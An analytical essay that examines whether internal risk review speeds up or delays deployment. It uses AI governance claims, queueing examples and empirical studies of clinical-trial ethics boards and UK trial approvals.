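# Does internal risk review speed up or delay the deployment of technology? The empirical record

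## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Internal risk review is a check for possible harm that an organisation requires before one of its own projects, models or products may go ahead. For example, a bank has independent staff test a credit model before loan officers rely on it, a hospital has an ethics committee read the plan of a clinical trial before any patient enrols, and a software team has a second engineer approve a change before it reaches users. Outside review is the same kind of check made by a regulator or another body that the organisation does not control. Companies, consultants and AI laboratories often claim that a clear internal review process also brings new technology into use sooner. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from banks, hospitals and software teams.

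### The claim and the case against it

CRA, a consulting firm, makes a careful version of the claim in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The paper covers model risk management (MRM), a bank's rules for listing, checking and monitoring the quantitative models it relies on. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced most of their 2011 guidance on MRM. CRA predicts that a bank with a durable framework, one that scales its checks to what is at stake in each model, "will be positioned to deploy AI faster and more confidently" than banks that treat model risk mainly as a compliance exercise. CRA offers no measurements to support this prediction, and it sells help with building such frameworks. It also concedes that bank boards may want independent evaluations of AI models before they approve them, and that such caution "may slow adoption".

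Dataiku, which sells AI software, makes a much stronger claim. It writes that companies with robust AI governance move "roughly an order of magnitude faster" than companies without it, or about ten times as fast.

People usually illustrate the claim with a car. In *AI Governance* (2026), Suraj Srinivasan, a professor at Harvard Business School, says that "the fastest cars need the best brakes". Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026) presents the management professor Hubert Pun's version, which uses Formula 1 cars. In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter had already written in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that motorcars travel faster "than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was defending patents, trade secrecy, long contracts and even some cartels, rather than safety checks. He argued that a firm will invest in an uncertain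 venture only if something protects it from the worst outcomes. He also wrote that the net effect depends on the circumstances, and he thought it quite conceivable that cartels everywhere would "sabotage all progress".

Schumpeter's idea that people attempt more when they have protection carries over to risk review. His brake analogy is weaker on delay, because brakes barely slow a driver on a clear road, while a required review holds up every project, including the harmless ones.

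Opponents of review argue that a required step takes time and, if nothing else about the project changes, can only push the finish date back. They also argue that reviewers have an incentive to delay, a point that critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, have worked out in detail. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* distinguishes two errors. If the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, reporters find them, and Congress holds hearings. If it holds back a good drug, the patients who would have benefited seldom learn that the drug existed. The first error therefore tends to be corrected, while the second can go unnoticed for years, so a reviewer who cares about his career will lean towards delay.

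Henry Miller, a former FDA official quoted in the essay, gives an example from the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin four months after the application arrived. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is one anecdote from a critic of the agency, and the rule it illustrates has exceptions. The essay concedes that well-organised AIDS patients did make officials answer for delay. Congress's own auditors also told a House subcommittee, in GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, that approvals took 20 months on average and kept important new drugs from the public.

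It is less clear how far the argument applies inside a company. An internal reviewer works alongside the people who want to launch, and those people will complain about a slow decision, which an unknown patient cannot do. That probably weakens the bias towards delay, but not for ideas that staff drop before submitting them, because no one complains about those. AI companies do not always claim that safety work saves time. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's model releases (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

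### Three comparisons and three outcomes

The dispute arises partly because people compare different things. Dataiku compares companies that have robust governance with companies that lack it, which is close to comparing review with no review. CRA compares banks that have a well-designed framework with banks that fill in forms. Both groups review their models, so the contrast is between clear review, which has known criteria, a known decision-maker and a predictable date, and unclear review, which has none of these. A third contrast, between light and heavy review, concerns the amount of checking. The White House (2025) drew on two of these contrasts in one announcement. The title of the memorandum it announced, "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust", presents governance as a way to speed up adoption, while an official blamed slow adoption largely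 on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Evidence on one comparison does not settle another. If a company publishes its review criteria and decisions then take half as long, the result shows that its old process wasted time, but not whether its projects would have gone faster with no review. A study comparing light and heavy review must measure harm as well as time, since a light review may be short because it misses problems.

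People also mean different things by "faster". Review time is the number of days from submission to decision. It leaves out preparation before submission and any steps after approval, so an organisation can shorten it on paper by refusing to accept files until they are perfect. The figure also depends on whose time is counted, since the GAO's 20 months included 17 months of the agency's time and 3 of the companies'. Time to deployment runs from the decision to pursue a project until it is in real use, which is what most readers will understand by a promise to "deploy AI faster". Adoption is how widely people use a technology once it is available. Review can slow deployment but raise adoption, for example if a product comes out a month late but reaches more users in its first year because customers trust it.

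Three comparisons and three outcomes make nine possible claims, and a company can be right about one of them and wrong about the next.

### How review saves time and how it costs time

Review can bring a project into use earlier only if it saves more time elsewhere than it takes. Advocates most often point to rework. They argue that a flaw takes an afternoon to fix if a reviewer finds it in the design, but months if it is found in the finished product. Software engineers have long treated this as a law. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of it to a single book and its related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had reported cost ratios above 100 to 1 between late and early repairs, but had not released the underlying figures. Menzies and colleagues then examined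 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later repairs did not take consistently or substantially more effort. All 171 projects used one development method, created by the employer of two of the researchers, so less disciplined teams might show a different pattern. The study also measured only repair effort, not the damage a fault does to users before it is fixed. Still, given these results, advocates cannot simply assume that catching a problem early saves a great deal of time.

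Review could also speed up deployment by preventing harm to users that would force a company to withdraw a product. A company in that position loses weeks repairing the product and often many more winning back customers. Because such withdrawals are rare but cause long delays, their effect on average speed is hard to measure in a small sample.

Review can also shorten the checks that buyers make. CRA explains that under the new US guidance, a bank that buys a model must understand its design, development data and performance, even when the seller keeps the code secret. A seller that has already tested and documented the model can provide this information in days, while another seller would need weeks. The buyer saves little time if it repeats every test instead of accepting the seller's documents.

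Finally, review may reduce hesitation among staff. ServiceNow's *3 ways AI governance fixes what's holding AI back* cites an Okta survey in which 69% of IT and security decision-makers named security concerns as a reason for slow adoption of AI agents. The survey is evidence of hesitation, but it doesn't show whether review relieves it. A visible review process could instead add to the hesitation by alerting people to risks they had not considered.

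Internal review can also slow deployment. Before the measured review time begins, teams must write descriptions, gather test results and estimate what could go wrong. CRA expects that many banks will need "significant effort" just to quantify their exposure to each model. After submission, the file waits in a queue, often for much longer than anyone spends reading it. The reviewer may then demand changes. Some of these prevent harm, which is the purpose of review, but all of them take time. Finally, people don't propose some projects because the process looks too burdensome. This effect is the hardest to see, and a study that draws its data from a review committee's files will miss it entirely.

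### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a company needs 10 weeks to build a product for business customers. Without internal review, customers take 8 weeks to check the product, and there is a 10% risk that some harm forces a reversal that adds 30 weeks. That risk adds 3 weeks on average (10% of 30). With review, customers take 3 weeks to check the product, and the risk of reversal falls to 2%, which adds 0.6 weeks on average.

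| | Building | Internal review | Buyer checks | Average loss to reversals | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Review of 4 weeks | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| Review of 12 weeks | 10 | 12 | 3 | 0.6 | 25.6 |

The review saves 7.4 weeks elsewhere in the project, 5 from buyer checks and 2.4 from reversals. It therefore speeds the company up if it takes less than 7.4 weeks and slows it down if it takes more. For a product with no outside buyers, the review saves only the 2.4 weeks from reversals, so even the 4-week review would cause a net delay. Cutting the review from 12 weeks to 4 saves 8 weeks in either case. A company that had done so could truthfully say that a better process had made it faster, even if it would have been faster still with no review.

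The average also differs from what most teams would experience. With a 6-week review, projects take 19.6 weeks on average, compared with 21 weeks without review. But nine out of ten unreviewed projects have no reversal and finish in 18 weeks, while a reviewed project without a reversal takes 19. Nearly every team would therefore find that review had added a week, even though it shortened the company's average. Interviewing project managers in such a company could easily lead to the wrong conclusion that review delays deployment overall.

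### Why the queue matters more than the reading

The difference between a 4-week review and a 12-week review need not come from more careful reading. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer who faces projects arriving at random and needing varying amounts of work:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of projects the reviewer could finish in a week of constant work, and arrivals is the average number submitted each week. The result is the average number of weeks from submission to decision. The formula holds only while arrivals stay below capacity; otherwise the queue grows without limit. With a capacity of 10 a week, each project takes the reviewer half a working day on average.

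| Arrivals per week | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average weeks to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 |

In every row, the reviewer does half a day of work on each project, and the project spends the rest of the time waiting. Idle time keeps decisions quick, though a manager who sees a reviewer idle one day in five may think the post is overstaffed. In the middle row, raising capacity from 10 to 12 projects a week would cut the average time from 2 weeks to 0.4.

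Tiered review can have much the same effect without hiring. It sorts projects by risk, so low-risk ones get a short check and high-risk ones a full review. In Pun's framework at Ivey Business School, for example, green projects proceed, yellow ones need more safeguards before they spread, and red ones pause. Suppose a fifth of the projects in the case of 9.5 arrivals a week are low-risk, and their own teams can clear them with a checklist. The reviewer then receives 7.6 projects a week, and the average time for those falls from 2 weeks to 0.42, about two working days.

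That figure assumes the low-risk projects took as much of the reviewer's time as the others. If they took half the average, the remaining projects are harder, so capacity drops to about 8.9 a week and the average time is 0.78 weeks. If the reviewer had always approved the low-risk projects in minutes, removing them frees almost no time and the queue stays about as long. Tiering therefore helps most where an organisation has been giving full reviews to projects that did not need them. It also creates a new way for review to fail, because a team can label a dangerous project low-risk.

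### What can mislead a comparison

The cleanest test would randomly assign half of a set of proposed projects to review, let the other half skip it, and record how many weeks each project took to deploy and how much harm it caused. Few organisations would agree to this, because they believe skipping review is dangerous. Most evidence instead comes from comparing organisations that chose different review processes, or one organisation before and after it changed its process.

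Organisations that choose formal review differ from the rest in other ways, and in AI they differ a good deal. A gap in deployment speed could therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who is in each group and not from the review itself. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies with more research and software capital per employee were more likely to buy OpenAI's enterprise product, and that higher revenue per employee in the year before was mostly associated with buying it too. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large US companies on their use of AI, and 67% of the high scorers in 2025 were technology companies. A rich technology company can deploy AI quickly and can also afford a governance team, so the two will tend to appear together even if neither affects the other. ServiceNow cites a McKinsey survey in which material benefits from AI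 were much more common among organisations that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI. Hardly any small company could spend that much, so size alone might explain the result.

Selection can also make review look slower than it is. Within a single company, the riskiest and most complicated projects get the heaviest review. These projects would have taken longest anyway, so anyone who simply compares light with heavy review will attribute all of that extra time to the review.

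A related problem is reverse causation, in which fast deployment leads a company to set up review. A company can manage two AI tools by conversation, but by the time it has two hundred it needs an inventory, a committee and written rules. A survey taken after these are in place will show strong governance alongside fast deployment. Srinivasan describes roughly this order when he says that AI adoption is growing faster than people can work out which brakes they need. To rule out reverse causation, a study has to establish when review began and how fast the company was deploying technology before then.

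Much of the evidence consists of opinions. IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?* relays survey results in which the share of organisations saying that responsible-AI policies had improved business outcomes was 7 percentage points higher than in 2024. Respondents may well be right, but people who helped to write a policy have reasons to favour it, and few people can know how long a project would have taken under different rules. In the software case, Menzies and colleagues asked 30 software researchers whether errors cost more to fix the longer they remain in a system. The median answer was 4 on a five-point scale of agreement, but data from the 171 projects did not support that belief.

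Before-and-after studies have their own weakness because they often start from an unusual baseline. Organisations tend to reform a review process when its backlog is at its worst, and such a backlog will often shrink without help. In the queue above, a fall in arrivals from 9.9 to 9.5 a week, too small for most managers to notice, would eventually cut the average time from 10 weeks to 2. If the company had issued new review guidelines in the same month, they would appear to have removed four-fifths of the delay.

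## Ethics review of clinical trials: one board or many

Medical researchers have worked under compulsory review for decades and have measured closely how long it takes. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it starts. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Its members include scientists and at least one person from outside the institution. They read the research plan, or protocol, and the patient consent form. They ask whether the risks are reasonable given what the study could teach, and whether patients will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can approve the study, ask for changes or reject it.

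Ethics review is internal when a hospital uses its own institutional review board (IRB) and external when it relies on a board at another university or on a company that sells ethics reviews. Since 2018, American policy has pushed hospitals towards external review, on the theory that one review for a whole study takes less time than dozens.

Studies of IRBs compare one way of organising boards with another, and most measure only time. They cannot show whether a trial would start sooner with no board, because approval is compulsory and hardly any comparable trials have gone ahead without it.

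### From protocol to first patient

A hospital that joins a trial has a good deal to do besides getting ethics approval. Hillery, Majkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials*, mapped the work as three tracks that can run side by side. On the first, the research team assigns duties, collects regulatory documents and trains on the protocol. On the second, the hospital agrees to rely on a shared board and gives whatever local approvals it still requires, and the shared board then approves the hospital as a site. On the third, the hospital and the trial's sponsor negotiate a contract. The hospital can enrol patients only when it has finished all three, so if it starts them together:

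time until a hospital can enrol = the longest of (staff preparation, ethics approval, contract)

Suppose the contract takes 20 weeks and ethics approval takes 12. If the two run at the same time, cutting approval to 4 weeks saves no time, because the contract still takes 20. If the hospital opens contract talks only after approval, the two steps take 32 weeks, and the same cut saves 8.

Real hospitals fall somewhere between these cases. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up*, timed the North American sites of nine large cardiovascular trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The median site took 255 days from receiving the final protocol to enrolling its first participant. Approval, which included the paperwork for shipping the study drug, took a median of 132 days, and the contract took 143.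 Sites could open after a median of 171 days and then took another 66 to enroll a patient. About half of them signed the contract first and waited a median of 30 more days for approval. The rest got approval first and waited a median of 46 more days for the contract. At those sites, a faster board could not have opened the trial sooner unless the contract talks were waiting on its decision.

Cancer centres often add committees of their own. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* (Ratnayake, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at the University of Kansas Cancer Center. Specialists in the disease first judge whether a trial meets a clinical need. A second committee assesses whether the centre has the staff and money for it, and a third examines the science and statistics. The protocol goes to the IRB only after these three reviews. The National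 Cancer Institute has set a target of 90 days for the whole start-up, but a survey of 61 North American centres found a median of 167 days.

### Why the United States moved to a single board

A trial at fifty hospitals could once require fifty boards to review the same protocol, each on its own schedule and free to ask for different changes. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent two already approved protocols to 35 more boards. None objected to either study, but the wait for a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, with a median of 38.5.

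Results like this supported having a single institutional review board (IRB) review each multi-site study. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, began requiring this in January 2018 for the multi-site studies it funds. In January 2020, the revised Common Rule, which most federal agencies apply to research on people, extended the requirement to most other multi-site research with federal support. HHS, the federal health department, holds the single board responsible for complying with the rule on behalf of all the sites. HHS also grants exceptions, listed in *Single IRB Exception Determinations*, including one for certain research during the COVID-19 emergency.

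The FDA oversees drug and device trials under a separate rule, whoever pays for them. In September 2022, *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* proposed making single review compulsory for these trials too. The FDA's economic analysis, *Institutional Review Boards*, predicted fewer duplicate reviews and an earlier start to research, which "could contribute to a faster introduction of those products into commercial use". On 10 February 2026 the old rule, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations, was still in force. Under it, institutions "may use joint review" or rely on another board but do not have to, so a company-funded trial could still need review by a different board at each hospital.

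### What happened when one board took over

*The efficiency of single institutional review board review* (2019) compares three trials that used a single IRB with two earlier ones that did not. The same six clinical sites of a federally funded reproductive medicine network ran all five. The average time from submission to initial approval fell from 66.7 days to 24.0, but the total time rose to an average of 111.2 or 123.3 days (the study gives both figures). Every institution still required some local approval, usually of the consent form's wording. The institutions also remained responsible for checking for conflicts of interest and adding or removing staff. On these figures, initial approval by the single board took only about a fifth of the total time.

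Five trials at six sites make a small sample, and the later trials may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways. The single IRB was also new to everyone, so some of the extra time could have been spent learning to use it. Still, the study is one of the few to follow the same sites before and after the change, and it is a clear example of the review step getting faster while the overall process got slower.

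European hospitals give a larger comparison, though a rougher one. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, collected the approval records of 66 centres in 18 countries that had all joined CENTER-TBI, an observational study of traumatic brain injury. Centres that needed only a local board waited a median of 50 days, and those whose protocol went first to a central board waited 138. The central systems were of three kinds:

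| Approval needed | Centres with data | Median days | Middle half of centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local board only | 10 | 50 | 29–102 |
| Central board, valid nationwide | 16 | 98 | 94–114 |
| Central board, then a brief local check | 15 | 104 | 62–224 |
| Central board, then a full local review | 17 | 189 | 140–270 |

Where hospitals reviewed the whole protocol again after central review, approval took about three months longer than where the central decision was final. Duplication explains only part of the gap, since even final central decisions took about twice as long as local ones. After a central submission, 73% of centres went through an extra round of questions, compared with 20% after a local one. Central boards may have read more carefully, or they may have been fussier.

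Each country has its own system, so comparing nationwide with local approval also means comparing countries. The nationwide group includes Denmark, France and Sweden, and the local group includes Spain and Serbia. Approval took one day in Serbia and in Romania, and 535 days at one centre in the United Kingdom, which has since changed its approval system. The choice between central and local boards probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

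The best evidence for central review comes from the cardiovascular trials, where Goyal and colleagues had data on the type of board for about 2,000 sites, far more than any other study here. Sites with a central board got approval in a median of 78 days, against 165 for sites with a local board, and enrolled their first participant after 199 days instead of 287. The advantage held in both the earlier and the later trials, so it doesn't simply reflect a general speeding-up over the years.

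The gain seems a little too large, however. Sites using a central board were 87 days ahead at approval and 88 days ahead when the first participant enrolled, so they seem to have kept the whole advantage. Yet the contract was the last obstacle at about half of all sites, where faster approval should have saved less time. One possible explanation is that many hospitals delay the contract until they have ethics approval. Another is that the clinics able to use a central board may have been smaller, simpler organisations that also signed contracts faster. The researchers did not adjust for the type of site, so 88 days is probably an upper estimate of the board's own effect.

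Shared ethics review can be slow for the first hospital and quick for the rest. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company with about a dozen staff set up a small trial of a monitoring device for children at four American children's hospitals. The first shared approval took 42 weeks, and the other three hospitals then joined in about 4 weeks each. Their own boards also needed 14 weeks on average. Together, shared and local processing added about six and a half months per hospital.

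A shared approval that takes 42 weeks is worthwhile for a trial with sixty sites. The benefit is less clear with four sites, because separate local boards can all review the protocol at the same time, whereas no site can join a shared approval until the first one exists. If each hospital's board had needed only its 14 weeks, all four might have been ready long before the first shared decision. The case is too small to show how often that happens.

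Naming a single board does not always end local review. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* covers 85 sites that all received approval from one board, and 40% of their submissions had also gone through local review. Together, these results suggest that a single IRB saves time when it replaces local reviews, but can easily cause delays when hospitals keep most of their own process and add the shared one.

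### The work outside the review clock

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, timed each stage of starting their study, STAR-2, at 14 hospitals. Nurses in the study noted down small failures in their daily work, such as a missing supply. Hospitals took an average of 45 business days to submit the application, 14 to get it approved and 30 more to begin, so the board's review took about a sixth of the total time.

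The long wait before submission is surprising because the organisers had sent every hospital a completed template. One site submitted within two days. Two others had put the study aside for accreditation visits and similar demands, and excluding those two sites, the average was 33 days. The 30 days at the end partly reflect the organisers' plan to start the hospitals in three waves. A board would also spend longer on a drug trial than on this study, which was minimal-risk and involved no patients.

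As a shortcut, the organisers had also let the hospitals accept the approval of the coordinating university in Texas, but only one did. Patel and colleagues suspect that hospitals feared trouble with federal regulators. In an earlier project in Michigan to prevent bloodstream infections, the board at Johns Hopkins had exempted the work from further review. After the results came out, the federal oversight office announced that the hospitals should have obtained full approval and patients' consent, which gave hospitals little reason to trust another institution's board.

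Preparation can also make a board look faster than it is. The sites in *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* spent an average of 100 days preparing their applications and then waited 39 business days for approval. Partners, the health system with the quickest approval, waited 11 business days, but that figure excludes the several years its researchers had already spent discussing and revising the plan with the IRB's leaders.

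Contract negotiations often take longer than ethics review. In Turgeon (2015), *Implementation process of a large multicenter study in trauma*, 17 Canadian trauma centres obtained ethics approval an average of 17.5 weeks after the study package went out. They needed 28.6 weeks to settle data-sharing and financial agreements, and they began screening patients after 33.4 weeks. If the two processes ran in parallel, halving the ethics time would have made little difference. In the children's device trial, contract talks averaged 41 weeks and budget talks 36. The company had drafted a standard contract, but no hospital would sign it without changes. Recruitment was then slow and the company was short of money, so it applied to the FDA with less than two-thirds of the planned patients. The agency asked for more data, which delayed the device's approval.

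Boards themselves can still be slow. Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025) gives a median of 60 days for new studies that needed the full board between July and September 2025. Expedited review, the lighter tier for studies with little risk, took 36 days.

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen et al., 2017) gives the best account of why some boards take longer than others. It covers 807 trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff held a professional certificate in IRB work. Boards that met more often were also faster, much as the queue formula predicts. Institutional accreditation made no difference. Three of the 15 committees handled only 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the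 unusually long reviews. Their median review took 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the rest.

Reviews by other offices mattered at least as much. Some trials also need extra reviews, such as a biosafety review or a coverage analysis, which determines which of a trial's costs insurers will pay. The median approval took 58 days at the three campuses where only 15% of trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and 85 days at the other two, where half of trials did. The gap remained among large late-stage trials alone, so it probably came from how the campuses interpreted the same policies rather than from the kind of research they did.

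Median approval time in the study fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Caligiuri and colleagues credit the monthly feedback that boards received on their performance. Feedback may have helped, but the fall does not show that it did, because they counted only trials that a board both received and approved during 2014. A protocol received in January could take eleven months and still be counted, while one received in September had to be approved within about four. The later quarters therefore excluded more of the slow reviews.

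### Redesigns that shortened the wait

The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-Time IRB Review* describes a procedure meant to eliminate the weeks of correspondence that follow a board meeting. The board aims to hear a new study within 14 to 20 days of receiving it, and the lead researcher and the study coordinator must attend. If members want changes, the researchers revise the documents while the board moves on to other business, then present them again and can leave with final approval.

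Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor, cites figures in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026) showing that ethics review turnaround fell from 63 days to 18.8. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* reports a similar drop, from 70.6 days to 20. The developers of the real-time process reported an overall reduction of 40%, so the larger reductions may come from a more favourable set of studies.

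Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* explains that when the scheme began, researchers nominated themselves and qualified only if boards had approved at least three of their protocols at the first meeting, with or without modifications, in the past two years. Their applications would have passed easily anyway. The college also required them to finish all departmental and ancillary reviews first, so the measured time excluded the kinds of review that caused the longest delays in California. The redesign surely saved some time by removing letters that could take weeks, but Ryan Spellecy, one of the developers, told Relias Media that it was "not a magic bullet". How much time it would save an ordinary researcher is unknown.

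At the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, approval became much faster when applicants had help. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* (Funkhouser, Levine and colleagues, 2011) describes a study that needed approval from dozens of VA medical centres to test an educational website for doctors. After a slow first phase, the researchers hired an IRB specialist, who prepared a standard packet of documents for each centre. Median approval time fell from 255 days to 94. The time from first contact to the first enrolled clinic also fell, from 323 days to 195, so faster approval did get the study started sooner.

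The specialist arrived with two physicians who took over recruitment, and by then the team had learned from its first 16 centres, so the study cannot separate these causes. It does show that most of the delay occurred outside the IRB. A research and development committee usually had to approve the project first, and this accounted for 93 of the 116 days in the overall median. The IRB then needed only two to four weeks. According to Funkhouser and colleagues, the specialist's packet helped because the research committees wanted to see much the same material.

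Hillery and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt, trying to get hospitals ready within 90 days. Their method combined a fixed workflow with a deadline for each task, a "site navigator" who met each hospital's team every week, and software that tracked progress. They applied it in full or in part to 13 trials between 2019 and 2024.

| Method | Trials | Site activations | Median days to activation | Activated within 90 days |
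|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, navigator and tracking | 6 | 160 | 133 | 31% |
| Workflow and tracking only | 3 | 52 | 191 | 0% |
| Navigator and tracking only | 4 | 96 | 277 | 0% |

All of these trials used a single IRB, but the median time for individual trials ranged from 56 to 320 days, so speed also depends a great deal on how people organise the other steps. Sites met their deadlines more often for ethics review and contracts than for the documents and training that they alone controlled.

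Nobody assigned the methods at random. Three trials lacked navigators because of staff shortages, which could slow a trial in other ways too. In four others, the leaders preferred to let hospitals work at their own pace, and leaders who dislike deadlines may get slower results under any system. Two of the six trials with the full method tested COVID-19 treatments at a time when hospitals gave such work priority, but the difference in activation time remained statistically significant without them. The method probably helps, though perhaps by less than the 144 days between the top and bottom rows. The hospitals did all the same tasks as before and mainly changed their order and deadlines.

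Faster start-up may also help a trial recruit. Ratnayake and colleagues looked at 315 completed cancer trials in Kansas and found that those which recruited at least 70% of their target had opened after a median of 140.5 business days, against 187 for the others. In their statistical model, each extra business day lowers the odds of reaching that 70% by 0.5%, so a delay of 50 days lowers them by about 22%. A site that joins a national trial late has less time before recruitment closes everywhere, which would explain the pattern. But a trial that doctors are keen on will probably open and fill quickly however it is reviewed.

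### Do review boards delay trials at all?

In 2026 this question led to a sharp exchange in a research ethics journal. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argued that ethics approval causes far more deaths than it prevents, because patients die waiting for treatments. He proposed that people with terminal illnesses should decide for themselves which experimental risks to accept, and that the IRB should only inform them. By Pearce's account, Min-Fu Tsan replied that there was no evidence that IRB review delays trials, and that the single-IRB rule had in any case removed the delays caused by using many boards. Tsan also argued that Pearce was mistaking research for treatment, and that American law already gives dying patients a way to try unapproved drugs.

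Pearce answered in July with several numbers, including a median of 216 days from a study's kickoff call to central IRB approval. That number comes from Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of time to regulatory approval*. The trial they studied was far from typical because it enrolled injured patients in emergencies, when they could not give consent. Researchers who want to do this must first consult the public in the area and tell people about the trial, and the organisers had planned four months for that work. More than half of the 216 days could therefore have gone to planned work before the board had anything to decide. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* describes an earlier emergency trial of the same kind, which two boards approved in 25 and 24 days.

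Pearce's second number is a median of 784 days for a stroke trial in several countries. By his own description, this is the time from the first submission to a regulatory authority until a site opened, so it includes regulatory review and everything else that happened in those two years. His third number is the fall from 63 days to 18.8 in Wisconsin, which he says directly proves that boards cause delay and that reform can cure it. The fall is good evidence that a board can reach the same decision sooner, at least for experienced applicants. It does not show that the trials began earlier, because nobody reported when they enrolled their first patients.

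Tsan's position, as Pearce reports it, is still the harder one to defend. In the cardiovascular trials, about half the sites had a signed contract and were waiting for approval, typically for a month. Drug-shipping documents took up some of that month, but it is hard to believe that the boards caused none of the delay. The claim that the single-IRB rule solved the problem is no easier to defend, because total time rose in the reproductive medicine network and hospitals elsewhere kept their local reviews. Pearce is also right that the rule leaves out many industry-funded trials, at least under the FDA's regulation as of February 2026.

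The evidence supports the statement in Pearce's reply that boards contribute to delay but are not its only cause, but it does not support his claim about deaths. Most of the studies behind that claim concern drug regulators. They include a 1973 analysis of the law that made companies prove their drugs work and a study that found a lag of 1,004 days between American and Chinese approval of drugs for rare diseases. IRBs control neither the law nor drug approvals. Estimating the deaths that boards cause would require knowing how much sooner successful treatments would reach patients if review were shorter, and the start-up studies do not follow trials that far.

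Pearce's favourite example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines in about ten months. He attributes its speed mostly to organisation. The government paid for manufacturing before the trial results were in, so steps that normally happen in sequence could run at the same time. The vaccine trials still went through ethics review, so the example supports running review alongside other work, as Hillery and colleagues did, more than it supports removing review.

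Neither Pearce nor Tsan appears to claim that review by a board makes a trial start sooner. Pearce writes that "one thing IRBs do not do is speed up research", and Tsan, in Pearce's account, claims only that boards do not slow it down.

### Whether review protects participants

A board can shorten its review time by reviewing less carefully. Caligiuri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure the quality of the reviews they timed, and none of the other timing studies compared harm to participants under faster and slower review. A hospital that adopted their recommendations could therefore speed up its reviews without anyone knowing whether its trials had become less safe.

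Boards rarely refuse a study. No board rejected CENTER-TBI at its European centres or the nurse study at its 14 hospitals. A low rejection rate doesn't show whether review is effective. A useless board would reject few studies, but so would a very effective one if researchers, knowing that it will read their protocol, remove the dangerous parts of a study before submitting it, as they may do.

The changes boards request are more informative. In the nurse study, boards worried that staff might feel unable to refuse if their supervisor invited them to take part. The organisers agreed to keep supervisors out of the consent process and to have them leave the room when consent was sought at a staff meeting. European boards questioned how relatives would consent for patients with brain injuries, and whether the extra scans and blood samples went beyond normal care. These are real protections, though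 the studies do not show how many people would have been harmed without them.

Some of the worst abuses took place before this kind of review existed. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis for decades to watch the disease progress. Public anger over the case led to the modern American rules. The case is a strong reason to have an independent committee read a protocol, but it offers little guidance on how many committees should. When two protocols that had already been approved went to 35 more boards, the boards took weeks or months and objected to neither. That result makes a fairly good case against requiring additional boards, but it has no bearing on whether to keep the first one.

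## The United Kingdom's faster trial approvals

In October 2025 the UK's medicines regulator announced that approving a clinical trial took 41 days on average, down from 91. Six months later the government announced that drug companies' trials were enrolling their first patient 122 days after the application, down from 169. The reviewers are outside bodies, but the case is relevant to internal review because the reforms mostly kept a compulsory check and changed how it worked. Sponsors, the companies or universities responsible for trials, got a single application, firm deadlines and a shorter route for low-risk trials. Companies that promise a clear review process usually mean something similar. Like the ethics board studies, these figures don't measure how fast trials would start with no review.

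### One application, two reviews

A trial of a medicine in the UK needs approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which assesses safety, and from a research ethics committee. Since January 2022, all such trials have had to go through Combined Review, described in the Health Research Authority's *Combined Review* (2026). The sponsor files one application, and the agency and the committee review it at the same time. They send their questions together, the sponsor answers once, and they issue a single decision. Excluding the sponsor's response time, a decision takes as long as the slower of the two reviews.

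The MHRA (2024) reported that its first assessments took an average of 26 days, and ethics committees took a median of 29 days in 2025. Reviews of that length would take about 29 days if done at the same time, compared with about 55 days if done one after the other.

The law gives the MHRA 30 days for its first assessment of a new trial. Until April 2026, the combined decision also had a 60-day limit, but the clock stopped while the sponsor answered questions. According to the Health Research Authority's *The way we measure and report on Combined Review is changing* (2026), sponsors had unlimited time to answer the ethics committee, so a trial could wait far longer than 60 days and still meet the limit.

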